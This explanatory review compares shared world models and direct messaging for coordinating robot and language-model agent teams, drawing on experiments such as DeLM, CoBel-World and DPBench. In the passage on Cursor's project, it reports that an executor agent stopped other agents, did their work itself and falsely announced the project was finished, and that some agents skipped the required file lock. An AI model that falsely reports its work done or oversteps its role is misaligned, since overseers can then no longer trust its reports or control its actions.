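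Sharing goals kept robots out of one another's way better than sharing beliefs did. When ten robots did the ordered task in 12 rooms, sharing goals prevented 91.56 per cent of the collisions at room doors, compared with 61.6 per cent for sharing beliefs. But robots couldn't learn where the blocks were from one another's goals, so they had to search more rooms themselves.

Teams that shared both beliefs and goals had no collisions, but they weren't significantly faster than teams that shared only beliefs. Robots sometimes chose rooms further away to avoid a teammate, which used up some of the time they had saved. Sharing goals therefore added little once the robots shared their beliefs.

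In 1994, Balch and Arkin reached a less favourable conclusion about elaborate communication. According to Wei and colleagues, the robots in that experiment communicated either nothing, their current behaviour, or the location of their target, and the more complex messages offered little benefit over the basic ones. Following a teammate was useful in that task because several robots could finish a target faster together, but it usually wastes a trip in Blocks World. A target location also conveys both a goal and a fact about the world, so the experiment is a poor test of whether agents should send goals or facts.

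### Why goals sometimes win

In *Measuring sharedness of mental models and its relation to team performance*, Harbers, van Riemsdijk and Jonker (2012) found that agents in Blocks World gained more from sharing intentions than from sharing knowledge of the world. Wei and colleagues found the opposite two years later, although the agents in the 2012 study also had to deliver blocks in order.

Singh, Sonenberg and Miller (2016), in *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks*, looked for an explanation in how the agents' jobs depend on one another. They ran 1,440 simulations with teams of either two agents or four, with the four split into two pairs. The main experiments used three kinds of task.

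| Task | What helped two agents more | What helped four agents more |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one agent or pair delivers the first three blocks, and the other delivers the last three | World knowledge | No significant difference |
| Reciprocal: two agents or pairs take turns, each with its own colours | World knowledge, by a smaller margin | Mostly intentions |
| Joint: agents deliver blocks in any order, but some blocks need two agents to lift them | Intentions | Intentions |

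In the sequential task with two agents, neither can take a block meant for the other. The message "I'm going to fetch the red block" is therefore useless to a partner that never fetches red blocks, but "The blue block is in room 7" can save it a long search. If the block is equally likely to be in any of nine rooms, an agent that searches them in random order visits five rooms on average to find it, so knowing the location saves four visits.

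With four agents, two can go for the same block, and announcing intentions prevents this. Sharing the locations of blocks can make the problem worse, because every agent looking for a block of that colour then heads for the same room. Singh and colleagues saw this happen in larger teams, where more communication sometimes made the agents slower. Across the experiments, they found no correlation between the number of messages and performance.

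They also tried sending different information to different agents. When four agents had to lift heavy blocks as well as deliver in sequence or take turns, sharing intentions only within each pair and world knowledge with everyone was significantly faster than the reverse. This makes sense because a block's location can help any agent that is told it, but a plan matters mainly to agents whose own plans might conflict with it.

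This explanation fits the results of Harbers and colleagues, whose team resembled the four-agent teams, but it doesn't fully account for those of Wei and colleagues. Their five or ten robots could all go for the same block, so intentions should have mattered a lot, yet beliefs helped more. Singh and colleagues call their own findings only partially consistent with that experiment and suggest that the difference may depend on how well agents use the information they receive.

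The contents of the messages may explain some of the difference. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a robot might announce that it wanted block 17 without saying what colour the block was. A teammate that hadn't seen the block couldn't tell which colour to fetch next, and Wei and colleagues give this as the reason why sharing goals did little to prevent duplicated work. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, goal messages carried more information. They included the block's colour, and "I have delivered this block" also counted as a message about intentions, although it reports a fact about the world. A fairer test would repeat the experiment by Wei and colleagues with the colour added to the goal messages.

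People working with an agent may benefit in the same way. In *Sharing human mental model with an AI agent to achieve team effectiveness*, by Nawar, Verhagen and colleagues, 24 participants played a Blocks World game with a software partner. Pairs took 1,904 time units on average without communication, 1,372 when they shared world knowledge, 1,185 when they shared intentions and 1,165 when they shared both. All three sharing groups were significantly faster than the group without communication, but each group had only six participants, so the differences among the three could easily be due to chance.

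### Working out what a teammate knows

To estimate the value of a message, A needs some idea of what B already knows and will do next. Language models can guess this without a hand-built probability model. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses these guesses to decide when agents should talk.

In CoBel-World, each agent stores its own beliefs and its beliefs about its partner's beliefs in a fixed format. If Bob reports an apple in the bedroom, Alice records that Bob believes the apple is there. She then predicts how the environment might change, makes her own plan and predicts Bob's. She sends a message if Bob seems to lack a fact he needs or if their plans seem to conflict, for instance because both intend to search the same room. Otherwise, she continues without sending a message.

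Wang and colleagues tested pairs of agents on two sets of simulated household and transport tasks. They compared CoBel-World with CoELA, whose agents communicate and then plan in a fixed routine, and CaPo, whose agents hold multi-round discussions when certain events occur. With GPT-4o, the results for the transport tasks were as follows.

| System | Share of objects delivered | Average tokens in messages |
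|---|---|---|
| CaPo | 79.4 per cent | 4,433 |
| CoELA | 80.7 per cent | 2,512 |
| CoBel-World | 85.1 per cent | 901 |

Across both sets of tasks and three language models, CoBel-World used 64 to 79 per cent fewer message tokens than whichever of the other two systems used fewer. It was also 4 to 28 per cent more efficient than the best alternative. However, these token counts exclude the text that agents generate to reason about each other's beliefs, so the saving in total computation may be smaller or may not exist. The case for CoBel-World is strongest where sending a message uses far more resources than reasoning about it.

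*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about predicting a teammate's actions. A simulated human and a robot, both controlled by the same language model, did 1,000 household tasks without being able to discuss their plans. In some runs, an agent could see what its partner was doing and perceiving when they were in the same room. In others, the agents automatically pooled all they knew about objects whenever they met. The table shows the results for the weakest and strongest of the four models tested.

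| What the agents received | Llama-3.1-8B: success rate, steps | DeepSeek V3.2: success rate, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 per cent, 4,214 | 82.3 per cent, 3,857 |
| Partner's activity | 58.8 per cent, 4,022 | 83.6 per cent, 3,112 |
| Object knowledge | 54.3 per cent, 4,914 | 82.2 per cent, 2,951 |
| Both | 62.3 per cent, 3,781 | 82.4 per cent, 2,794 |

Pooling knowledge about objects reduced the number of steps DeepSeek took by nearly a quarter. Seeing its partner's activity cut DeepSeek's unnecessary object moves from 38.2 to 28.1 per cent of its actions. Llama performed worse with pooled knowledge alone, even though the information was free, instant and accurate. This doesn't contradict the proof by Pynadath and Tambe, which covers teams that make the best possible use of what they hear. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that Llama couldn't interpret the new information because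 the agents' records didn't include who had moved an object or who had reported it.

When the researchers also made each agent predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. Each setting was run only once, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. A plausible reason is that agents left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them.

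CoBel-World's agents also rely on predictions, but they use them partly to decide whether to send a message. If Alice wrongly expects a conflict, she may send an unnecessary message, and Bob can correct her. The agents in the household experiment had no way to check a wrong guess with their partner. This difference may explain why prediction helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, though the tasks and most of the models also differed. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of CoBel-World that updates and predicts beliefs, the average time for household tasks rose from 52 to 68 steps. But that part also tracks what the agents have seen and heard, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of prediction.

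## Which works better for teams of language model agents?

A language model agent chooses each action by processing its context, the text given to the model at that moment. This includes the agent's instructions, a record of its earlier steps and whatever it has read. Agents in a team can share a file, code repository, task list or memory store, or they can send messages directly into one another's contexts.

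A common store helps language model agents less than it helped Python-DTU's agents, which were ordinary programs that could look up any entry with very little computation. A language model agent has to read an entry into its context, which uses tokens, before the entry can affect its choices. Suppose a shared file contains the note "the login test fails on Windows". If agent 1 has read the note and agent 2 hasn't, their world models differ, even though both could open the file at any time.

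Agents that read everything in the shared store would read at least as much as if every note were sent to every teammate, and far more if they reread the whole store at every step. Text that an agent has read also usually stays in its context, so the model processes it again at every later step, although providers charge less for repeated text.

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) measured such overheads on a small task. Four agents, responsible for the plan, flights, hotel and budget, arranged a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500. All three versions used GPT-4o mini.

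| How the agents worked together | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results passed along a fixed path | 4 | 138 | 45 |
| Every agent saw the state of a shared environment | 4 | 296 | 204 |
| A planner delegated to the other agents by role | 7 | 2,677 | 463 |

Showing every agent the shared state used about twice as many input tokens as passing on only what the next agent needed. The third version ran on CrewAI, an existing software framework that makes a second model call for every tool result, so its total is weak evidence about delegation in general.

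Designers can also have a model write the shared state. In Concordia, a framework for simulating characters in a common world, a "game master" model interprets each agent's action and describes what happens. Orogat and colleagues found that Concordia typically took 30.6 seconds to handle the question "What is 2+2?", while a minimal version of the same design, in which ordinary code updated the world, took 0.5 seconds. Maintaining a shared world can therefore be fast if a model doesn't have to narrate it. Whether a shared world helps also depends on which model the agents use. Pooled knowledge about objects saved DeepSeek many steps in the simulated households but made Llama less successful.

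A larger context also doesn't ensure that a model finds what it needs. When Orogat and colleagues tested the memory of single agents, replaying eight times as much recent text raised the fact-retrieval score only slightly, from 32.3 to 33.9 per cent. An agent using the same model scored 44.9 per cent when it searched a memory store and kept a short stretch of recent text. Reading selectively can therefore work better and cost less, but it makes two agents more likely to have read different things.

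### A team without a main agent

In many teams of coding agents, a main agent divides up the work, gives each part to a subagent and combines the results. Two systems from 2025 revived the blackboard design. Agents in Han and Zhang's system reason about a problem by posting messages on a common board, and agents in Salemi and colleagues' system volunteer information when a request for data appears. But *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither system is free of central control, since a control agent still decides whose turn it is or what request goes on the board. Hearsay-II relied on a scheduler in a similar way.

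Mao and colleagues built DeLM, a system with no control agent. Its agents share a log and a task queue, and each has its own copy of the project files.

1. The first agent claims part of the task and lists other parts in the queue. After that, any agent can add an item or claim an open one. The software accepts only the first claim on an item, and an agent can hold only one unfinished claim.
2. As soon as an agent has a usable result, it adds a short entry to the log. The entry can record a fact, a failed approach or a finished piece of work, and it can have files attached.
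3. An agent that reads the log sees only what is new since its last visit, including what its teammates are working on. It can open attached files or copy them into its own workspace, but the software refuses a copy that would overwrite the agent's own changes.
4. Agents never edit old entries. If an agent finds a mistake, it adds a new entry that describes the mistake.
5. Each agent puts together and submits its own complete solution.

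In one task, for example, two agents designing an optical device began adjusting the same five measurements. One noticed the other's claim, stopped its search and went back to improving a different part of the design.

The main tests used ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents use the command line, and ten from DeepSWE v1.1, a set of software engineering problems. Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with Codex and Claude Code, the coding programs of OpenAI and Anthropic, and with AOrchestra, a research system in which a main agent creates subagents as needed. DeLM ran on top of Codex or Claude Code and used the same model as the systems it was compared with. The Terminal-Bench results are averages over three runs.

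| System | GPT-6 Astra: accuracy, time, cost per task | Claude Opus 5.5: accuracy, time, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.7 per cent, 26.9 minutes, $9.01 | 81.7 per cent, 130.8 minutes, $20.31 |
| Main agent with built-in subagents | 71.7 per cent, 20.0 minutes, $25.80 | 80.0 per cent, 138.6 minutes, $30.88 |
| AOrchestra | 70.0 per cent, 25.8 minutes, $11.94 | 76.7 per cent, 157.2 minutes, $24.22 |
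| DeLM, two agents | 85.0 per cent, 17.5 minutes, $13.65 | 93.3 per cent, 64.8 minutes, $17.91 |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7 per cent, 13.2 minutes, $23.90 | 89.2 per cent, 52.5 minutes, $29.98 |

Every DeLM agent's solution counted towards the accuracy figure, so the team could not raise its accuracy by picking the best of several attempts. Four agents finished sooner than two but were slightly less accurate. Mao and colleagues explain that in a larger team, each agent builds less of its solution itself and depends more on parts from its teammates.

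Extra spending doesn't explain DeLM's lead. With Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, two DeLM agents together cost less than one Claude Code agent. On DeepSWE the two setups cost nearly the same, $12.15 and $12.01, and DeLM solved 88.3 per cent of the tasks to Claude Code's 71.7. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports, DeLM and AOrchestra both cost $0.24 per task with Gemini 3 Flash, and DeLM scored 63.7 per cent to AOrchestra's 55.3.

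A stronger model doesn't explain it either, since each comparison used the same model on both sides. Mao and colleagues also ran two DeLM agents on the much cheaper DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The pair matched the 88.3 per cent that a single Codex agent with GPT-6 Astra scored on DeepSWE. They cost $0.33 per task instead of $9.40, but took about six minutes longer. One DeepSeek agent alone scored 76.7 per cent.

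Removing the main agent probably made teams faster. On one task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73 per cent of its time waiting for subagents, while four DeLM agents waited 2 per cent of the time and finished 5.5 times sooner. But some of the problems with main agents came from the particular software. Asking Claude Code to use subagents on DeepSWE cut its accuracy from 71.7 to 50.0 per cent. In many of the failed runs, the main agent held back the final version of the code while it waited for subagents, which Claude Code shuts down after ten minutes of idle waiting. A longer limit might have saved some of those runs without changing how the agents communicated or which one was in charge.

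### Replacing the log with messages

Mao and colleagues also tested versions of two-agent DeLM on Terminal-Bench, changing one feature at a time. In one version, the agents sent messages directly to each other instead of using the log. Nothing else changed, so they presumably still shared the task queue. The table compares each version's speed with that of a single agent.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
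|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 1.54 times as fast | 2.02 times as fast |
| Direct messages instead of the log | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Log entries only after an agent finishes its item | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Log, but no information about who is doing what | 0.87 | 0.82 |

With messages, the average time rose from 17.5 to about 25 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and from 65 to about 127 minutes for Opus 5.5. Mao and colleagues think agents miss findings and corrections more easily when these don't build up into a record they can return to. The researchers also designed the whole system around the log and had less reason to refine the version with messages, which may have contributed to the difference.

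The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Replacing the log lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 3.0 points, while the complete system's accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs. The pair with messages still did about ten points better than a single agent. None of the three changes lowered either model's accuracy by more than 3.3 points, so most of DeLM's advantage in accuracy must come from something else. It might come from having a partner at all, or from DeLM's instructions to its agents, such as to check their solutions against the original task and deal with every relevant failure in the log before submitting.

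Agents that shared a log but couldn't see what their partner was working on were slower than agents that sent messages, and slower than one agent alone. They claimed overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it. In the Blocks World experiments, too, announcing intentions helped most when agents could go for the same block.

### Reading costs and private copies

DeLM keeps reading costs low by limiting what agents have to read. The log averaged less than 15,000 tokens at the end of a task. Reading it accounted for 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the total cost with Opus 5.5 and 7.7 to 17.7 per cent with GPT-6 Astra.

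However, the share of their budget that agents use to read the log grows with the size of the team. On Terminal-Bench with GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 9.2 per cent for two agents to 17.7 per cent for four. If it kept doubling whenever the team doubled, it would reach about 70 per cent for 16 agents. Mao and colleagues tested at most four agents, so they couldn't tell whether the trend would continue.

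The agents' models differed despite the log. Across 720 agent runs, agents copied files from teammates 5,237 times, and in 80.3 per cent of the runs an agent later copied a newer version of a file it already had, having worked with the old one until then.

Notes in ordinary language are also poorly suited to exact data. On OOLONG, a test of classifying and counting many entries, DeLM scored 53.3 per cent with GPT-5, while a system that stored the text as a program variable and analysed it with code scored 56.0 per cent. A combination of the two scored 64.0 per cent and cost less than either. The agents in the programming contest did not have this problem because their shared stores held structured data.

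### Five philosophers with five forks

In DeLM, the software decides which agent gets an item when two claim it. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language model agents can sort out competing claims themselves, using the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra formulated in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each waits for a second fork and nobody can eat. Computer scientists call this a deadlock.

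Each episode lasts up to 30 steps. At each step, every agent sees the two forks beside it and can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds or wait. All five agents act at the same time. Without communication, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 per cent. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13 per cent.

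Random agents can do well here because the five philosophers' situations are identical, so agents that reason identically all reach for the same side. The agents need some way to make different choices. Identical reasoning helped in the joint computation with three goals because the common plan gave each agent a different part.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 or 30 episodes each.

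| What the agents received | Episodes with deadlock | Meals per step for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 90.0 per cent | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7 per cent | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0 per cent | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0 per cent | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85.0 per cent | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90.0 per cent | 0.27 |
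| Memory of three steps and one round of messages | 80.0 per cent | 0.17 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5.0 per cent | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0 per cent | 0.28 |
| A fixed rule about which fork to take first | 0 per cent | 0.73 |

In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at once and cannot change them after hearing the others. With three rounds, they can notice and settle conflicts before they act. The agents did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, which was evidently often enough for this to work.

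Three rounds took four to five times as many model calls and produced a little under four times as many meals, so meals per call did not improve. The fixed rule, a simple locker-room agreement, produced more meals with fewer calls. It required even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take the left, which added one paragraph to the instructions and no extra calls.

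Remembering past steps made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that these agents only needed a better picture of the world, but it isn't evidence against shared stores, because each agent remembered only its own observations and actions and couldn't read the others' plans. If the philosophers had posted their intended moves on a shared board, read everyone else's and revised their own before acting, they would have had much the same information as three rounds of messages gave them. The experiment also never combined memory with three rounds of messages.

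Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried most of these remedies only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks. The only one they also tried on Llama 4 Maverick was a single round of messages, which didn't help either model. A model that rarely deadlocks has less to gain from extra rounds.

### Who can hear whom

When agents rely on messages, designers must also decide which agents can talk to each other. Orogat and colleagues compared several networks of 4 to 100 agents in which each agent could message only its direct neighbours. They kept the model, instructions and tasks the same.

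Sparse networks were good enough when an agent only had to coordinate with its neighbours. In one task, each agent had to choose a colour different from its neighbours', and with 100 agents the success rate was 81 to 98 per cent, depending on the network. But when all the agents had to agree on one value, only teams in which every agent could reach every other succeeded consistently.

Connecting every agent to every other means more messages per round, but it needn't use more tokens overall. Fully connected agents agreed in three rounds, whatever the size of the team. With 100 agents, they used 2.6 million tokens, while the sparse networks of that size used 5.7 to 18.3 million over 11 to 19 rounds and didn't agree.

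A common store could also give all the agents access to one another's information, but Orogat and colleagues left one out because it would have made every network equally well connected. Their results therefore show that agents need this access to reach agreement, but not whether a store or messages should provide it. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

### When nothing is there to collide over

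Some tasks don't require agents to coordinate their actions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate probabilities for 100 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They compared five ways of organising the work, all with the same tools and prompt template and with web search off. They let the total number of tokens vary because they consider it a consequence of the design.

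The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores 0.04.

| How the agents worked | Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages, each passing its work to the next | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
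| Three independent agents, with an average at the end | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| A planner with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Agents that criticise one another's answers | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Agents that revise until they agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

The market's prices scored 0.152, so no team beat them. None of the differences between pairs of teams was statistically significant in the standard tests. The teams differed much more clearly in cost. Agents that exchanged no information did about as well as the planner with its specialists, at a third of the cost. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it would take more than a million questions to detect a difference in accuracy as small as the one between those two teams.

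Independent agents can't interfere with each other when they only produce estimates for someone to average, and their separate mistakes may partly cancel out. Coding agents have more to gain from communication because the pieces of code they write have to work together.

The comparisons so far differ a good deal in what they can show about the medium.

| Comparison | Same model? | Equal tokens or cost? | What changed |
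|---|---|---|---|
| DeLM and its rivals (Mao and colleagues) | Yes | Nearly equal cost in some settings | Medium, instructions, number of agents and often who was in charge |
| DeLM with and without its log (Mao and colleagues) | Yes | No | Medium for sharing findings |
| Rounds of messages (Hasan and BusiReddyGari) | Yes | No | Chances to revise a plan |
| Networks (Orogat and colleagues) | Yes | No | Who could reach whom |
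| Forecasting teams (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov) | Yes | No | What agents saw of one another's work, and who decided |

Only the second comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the medium. It favours the shared log for speed, but it covers only ten coding tasks and teams of two. A better test would give both teams the same token budget and the same findings at the same moments, with one team reading the findings in a log and the other receiving them as messages.

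### Locks on a shared file

Companies have run much larger teams than these, though without controlled comparisons. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) described how Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents on a single project. In one case, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

At first, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file while it checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without locking it. A team of 20 slowed to the pace of two or three agents and spent most of the time waiting. Lin adds in a later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

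Cursor then dropped the locks. Agents could read the file freely, but the system rejected an agent's change if another agent had altered the file since the first one read it. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the whole project.

In the next design, a planner wrote instructions and an "executor" agent assigned the work, but the whole team had to wait for its slowest worker. Cursor then had the executor do the planning too, which overloaded it. The executor randomly stopped running agents. It also did the work itself and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

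The final design has a hierarchy of planners, each responsible for part of the project and able to delegate smaller parts to planners below it. Workers take tasks from the planners, work on their own copies of the code and don't communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task one written report, which includes any concerns and unexpected findings. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Lin reports that it ran for a week without human intervention.

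Cursor thus replaced the shared coordination file with short messages sent up a hierarchy. But the code remained a shared store, because the workers merged their changes into one repository and the planners kept reading the latest version. The agents in each run, often several hundred, also worked on one large machine, so the project didn't test how a shared store performs over a network. Cursor had also switched from Opus 4.5 to versions of GPT-5 during its early work, so the new structure can't account for all of its progress.

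Anthropic had more success with locks. *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (skybrian-links.exe.xyz, 2026) quotes the company's February report, which describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Writing it took nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 of model use.

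Each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small file named after the task to a shared folder. Anthropic explains that if two agents claimed the same task, git, the software that managed the shared repository, forced the second to choose another. In a simplified version of the procedure described in UT Austin course slides, an agent records its claim, fetches the latest changes and uploads the claim before starting work. When it finishes, it merges its teammates' changes into its own and deletes the claim.

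Differences between the two kinds of lock could explain the different outcomes. Cursor's agents all needed the same lock for every update, so one agent that forgot to release it could hold up all the others. Anthropic's agents had a separate lock for each task, so a forgotten lock would block only that task, and git rejected duplicate claims without relying on the agents to follow a rule. DeLM's queue works similarly. Software should probably enforce the claims, and agents probably shouldn't all have to wait for one lock. The outcomes don't show that language model agents can't share a store.

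Locks on tasks don't prevent every conflict. Anthropic's agents often had to reconcile incompatible changes when they merged their work, although the company says Claude could handle this. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* notes that the agents slowed down when their tasks became closely linked, as happened when they tried to compile Linux. Anthropic solved this by compiling some files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. The agents could then narrow down which files caused a failure and work on separate problems again.

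### Should only one agent write?

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, was long sceptical of teams of language model agents. In a session recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), its co-founder Walden Yan argued that information gets lost as it passes from agent to agent. In one of his examples, one agent draws the bird for a clone of the game Flappy Bird while another draws the background. Both can follow their instructions perfectly and still produce pictures in styles that don't match, because the instructions didn't specify a style.

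A shared log would help with this only if the agents wrote down such choices, which they may not notice they are making. A single agent that does all the drawing has its earlier choices in its context without having to report them.

In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it now used several agents in a few specific ways. Under its rule, additional agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", so only one agent at a time changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes examples in which one agent reviews another's code, or a small, fast model asks a larger one for help.

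Research tasks suit this rule because many agents can read different sources while one writes the answer. AI Engineering Playbook's *Multi-agent debate* reports that Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent directs several others, did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on the company's internal tests. It also cost much more, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing up the work and how much from spending more on it.

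Products for programmers already combine shared state with messages. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes Claude Code's experimental agent teams, which use a shared task list, direct messages between agents and file locks. The list shows which agent has each task, and an agent can ask a teammate about its work without adding the exchange to every agent's context.

DeLM comes close to Cognition's rule without a lead agent, because each agent alone writes to its own solution and chooses which of its teammates' files to copy. Cursor's workers, by contrast, all changed the same code. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, a single mistake could halt the whole system because many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin accepted a small, steady number of errors and suggests having an agent clean up a separate copy of the code before each release.

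## How do false or misread reports spread under each design?

A false entry in a shared world model looks like any other entry, so agents act on it until one of them finds evidence against it. By contrast, when one of Cursor's agents broke the shared code, the others got an error.

### The path of one false report

Suppose robot 4 in the mine mistakes a reflection for water and reports that tunnel 7 has flooded. If the team keeps one common map, every robot that reads the entry avoids the tunnel. When robot 2 later finds the tunnel dry, it corrects the entry, and every robot that reads the map from then on gets the correction. Robots that read the false entry earlier won't learn of the correction unless they read the map again or another robot tells them, so robot 5, halfway along a detour, may finish it unnecessarily.

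With messages, robot 4 tells robot 1, robot 1 tells robot 3, and robot 3 tells robot 5. Robot 2 never hears of the flood, but every robot in the chain has its own false copy, and the correction has to reach all of them. If it misses robot 5, that robot may later report the flood back to robot 1. Unless the report carries its original time, robot 1 can't tell whether this is the old mistake or a new flood. The wording can also change along the way, from "tunnel 7 may be flooded" to "tunnel 7 is flooded" to "the lower tunnels are flooded".

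A common store spreads the error faster, but the robots don't necessarily believe it for longer. Suppose robot 4 notices its mistake after 20 minutes. If all the robots keep rereading the common map, each is wrong for 20 minutes. If a message takes five minutes per link, robot 5 hears of the flood after 15 minutes and gets the correction after 35, so it is also wrong for 20 minutes. Messages work better if a robot along the way checks the report before passing it on, and worse if the correction gets lost.

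### Counting one observation twice

Combining reports can mislead a team even when every report is honest. Suppose robots 1 and 2 each estimate how far along a tunnel a fallen beam lies. Each estimate has a variance of 4 square metres, so its typical error is about 2 metres. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when the robots average their estimates. The reciprocals of the variances add up to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the average has a variance of 2 square metres.

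Now suppose robot 2 hasn't seen the beam and only repeats an estimate that originally came from robot 1. Averaging a number with itself changes nothing, so the true variance is still 4. But if robot 1 doesn't recognise the estimate as its own, it repeats the earlier calculation and gets a variance of 2, an error known as double counting.

The false confidence grows when robots keep exchanging estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) describes robots that take turns sending each other their latest estimate and treat whatever they receive as independent. If robots A and B each start with one real measurement with a variance of 4, they get the following results.

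| Exchange | Variance the robot claims | True variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B adds A's estimate | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2. A adds B's estimate | 1.33 | 2.22 |
| 3. B adds A's estimate | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| 4. A adds B's estimate | 0.50 | 2.13 |
| 5. B adds A's estimate | 0.31 | 2.11 |

Combining the two measurements can't reduce the variance below 2, however often the robots exchange them. After the fifth exchange, B expects an error of about 0.55 metres, but its typical error is about 1.45 metres. This overconfidence also makes mistakes harder to correct. If B takes a new measurement with a variance of 4, it gives that measurement a weight of only 7 per cent, when it would give it a weight of about a third if it knew its true variance.

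Recording where data came from prevents this. If the robots exchange labelled measurements and calculate their estimates from the whole set, as in the earlier example of averaging positions along a tunnel, each measurement counts only once. The variance then stays at 2 however often they exchange data, though the list they send keeps growing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots exchange "innovations" where possible. An innovation is the difference between a new measurement and the robot's prediction, and innovations from different robots are closer to independent than their complete estimates are. The same work advises designers to keep comparing actual errors with the claimed variances, since a lasting mismatch suggests an overlooked correlation or some other fault.

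When a robot can't find out how two estimates are related, it can use covariance intersection. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives the formula, which for a single quantity is

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates, V is the variance of the combined one, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The two weights add up to 1, whereas the ordinary sum counts both estimates in full. With two variances of 4, the result is 4 for any ω, which is correct for an echo. If the estimates really are independent, the robot gives up accuracy it could have had, because the variance could have been 2.

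For a single quantity, covariance intersection never does better than the more accurate of the two estimates. It is more useful when each estimate is more accurate in a different direction. Suppose robot 1 knows the beam's position along the tunnel with a variance of 1 and across it with a variance of 9, and robot 2 has the reverse. With equal weights, the combined inverse variance in each direction is 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 1/9 = 0.556, which gives a variance of 1.8. Treating the estimates as independent would give 0.9. If both robots' stated variances are correct, the true variance can't exceed 1.8, whatever the correlation between the estimates. Covariance intersection therefore prevents overconfidence due to unknown correlation, but it can't correct a false report.

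A common store doesn't prevent double counting either. If an agent reads an entry and adds its own conclusion as a new entry, the store holds two entries based on one observation. The same is true when the entries are claims in ordinary language. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns that language model agents can converge on an incorrect belief, so their agreement alone is weak evidence that they are right.

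### Two cleaners who contradict themselves

When an agent learns that one of its beliefs is wrong, it has to decide what else to stop believing. In the seminar proceedings from DTU Informatics, John Larsen illustrates the problem with two robot vacuum cleaners. Both start out believing that rooms 1 and 3 are dirty and room 2 is clean. One cleans room 1 and the other cleans room 3. They then meet in room 2 and tell each other which rooms are clean. Each adds the news to its beliefs without removing anything, so each now believes the room its partner cleaned is both dirty and clean.

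The contradiction arises because an outdated belief stayed in place, even though neither robot reported anything false. Larsen used Jason, a platform for agents that reason from logical beliefs. By default, Jason adds new beliefs without checking them against old ones. The robots' next actions are therefore hard to predict, and they may set off to clean a room that is already clean.

Belief revision keeps an agent's beliefs consistent when new information arrives. If a new belief contradicts an existing one, the agent has to withdraw one of them, and Larsen's program offers two ways of doing this. Contraction by coherence removes as little as possible and keeps the conclusions the agent drew from the withdrawn belief. Contraction by reason-maintenance removes those conclusions as well.

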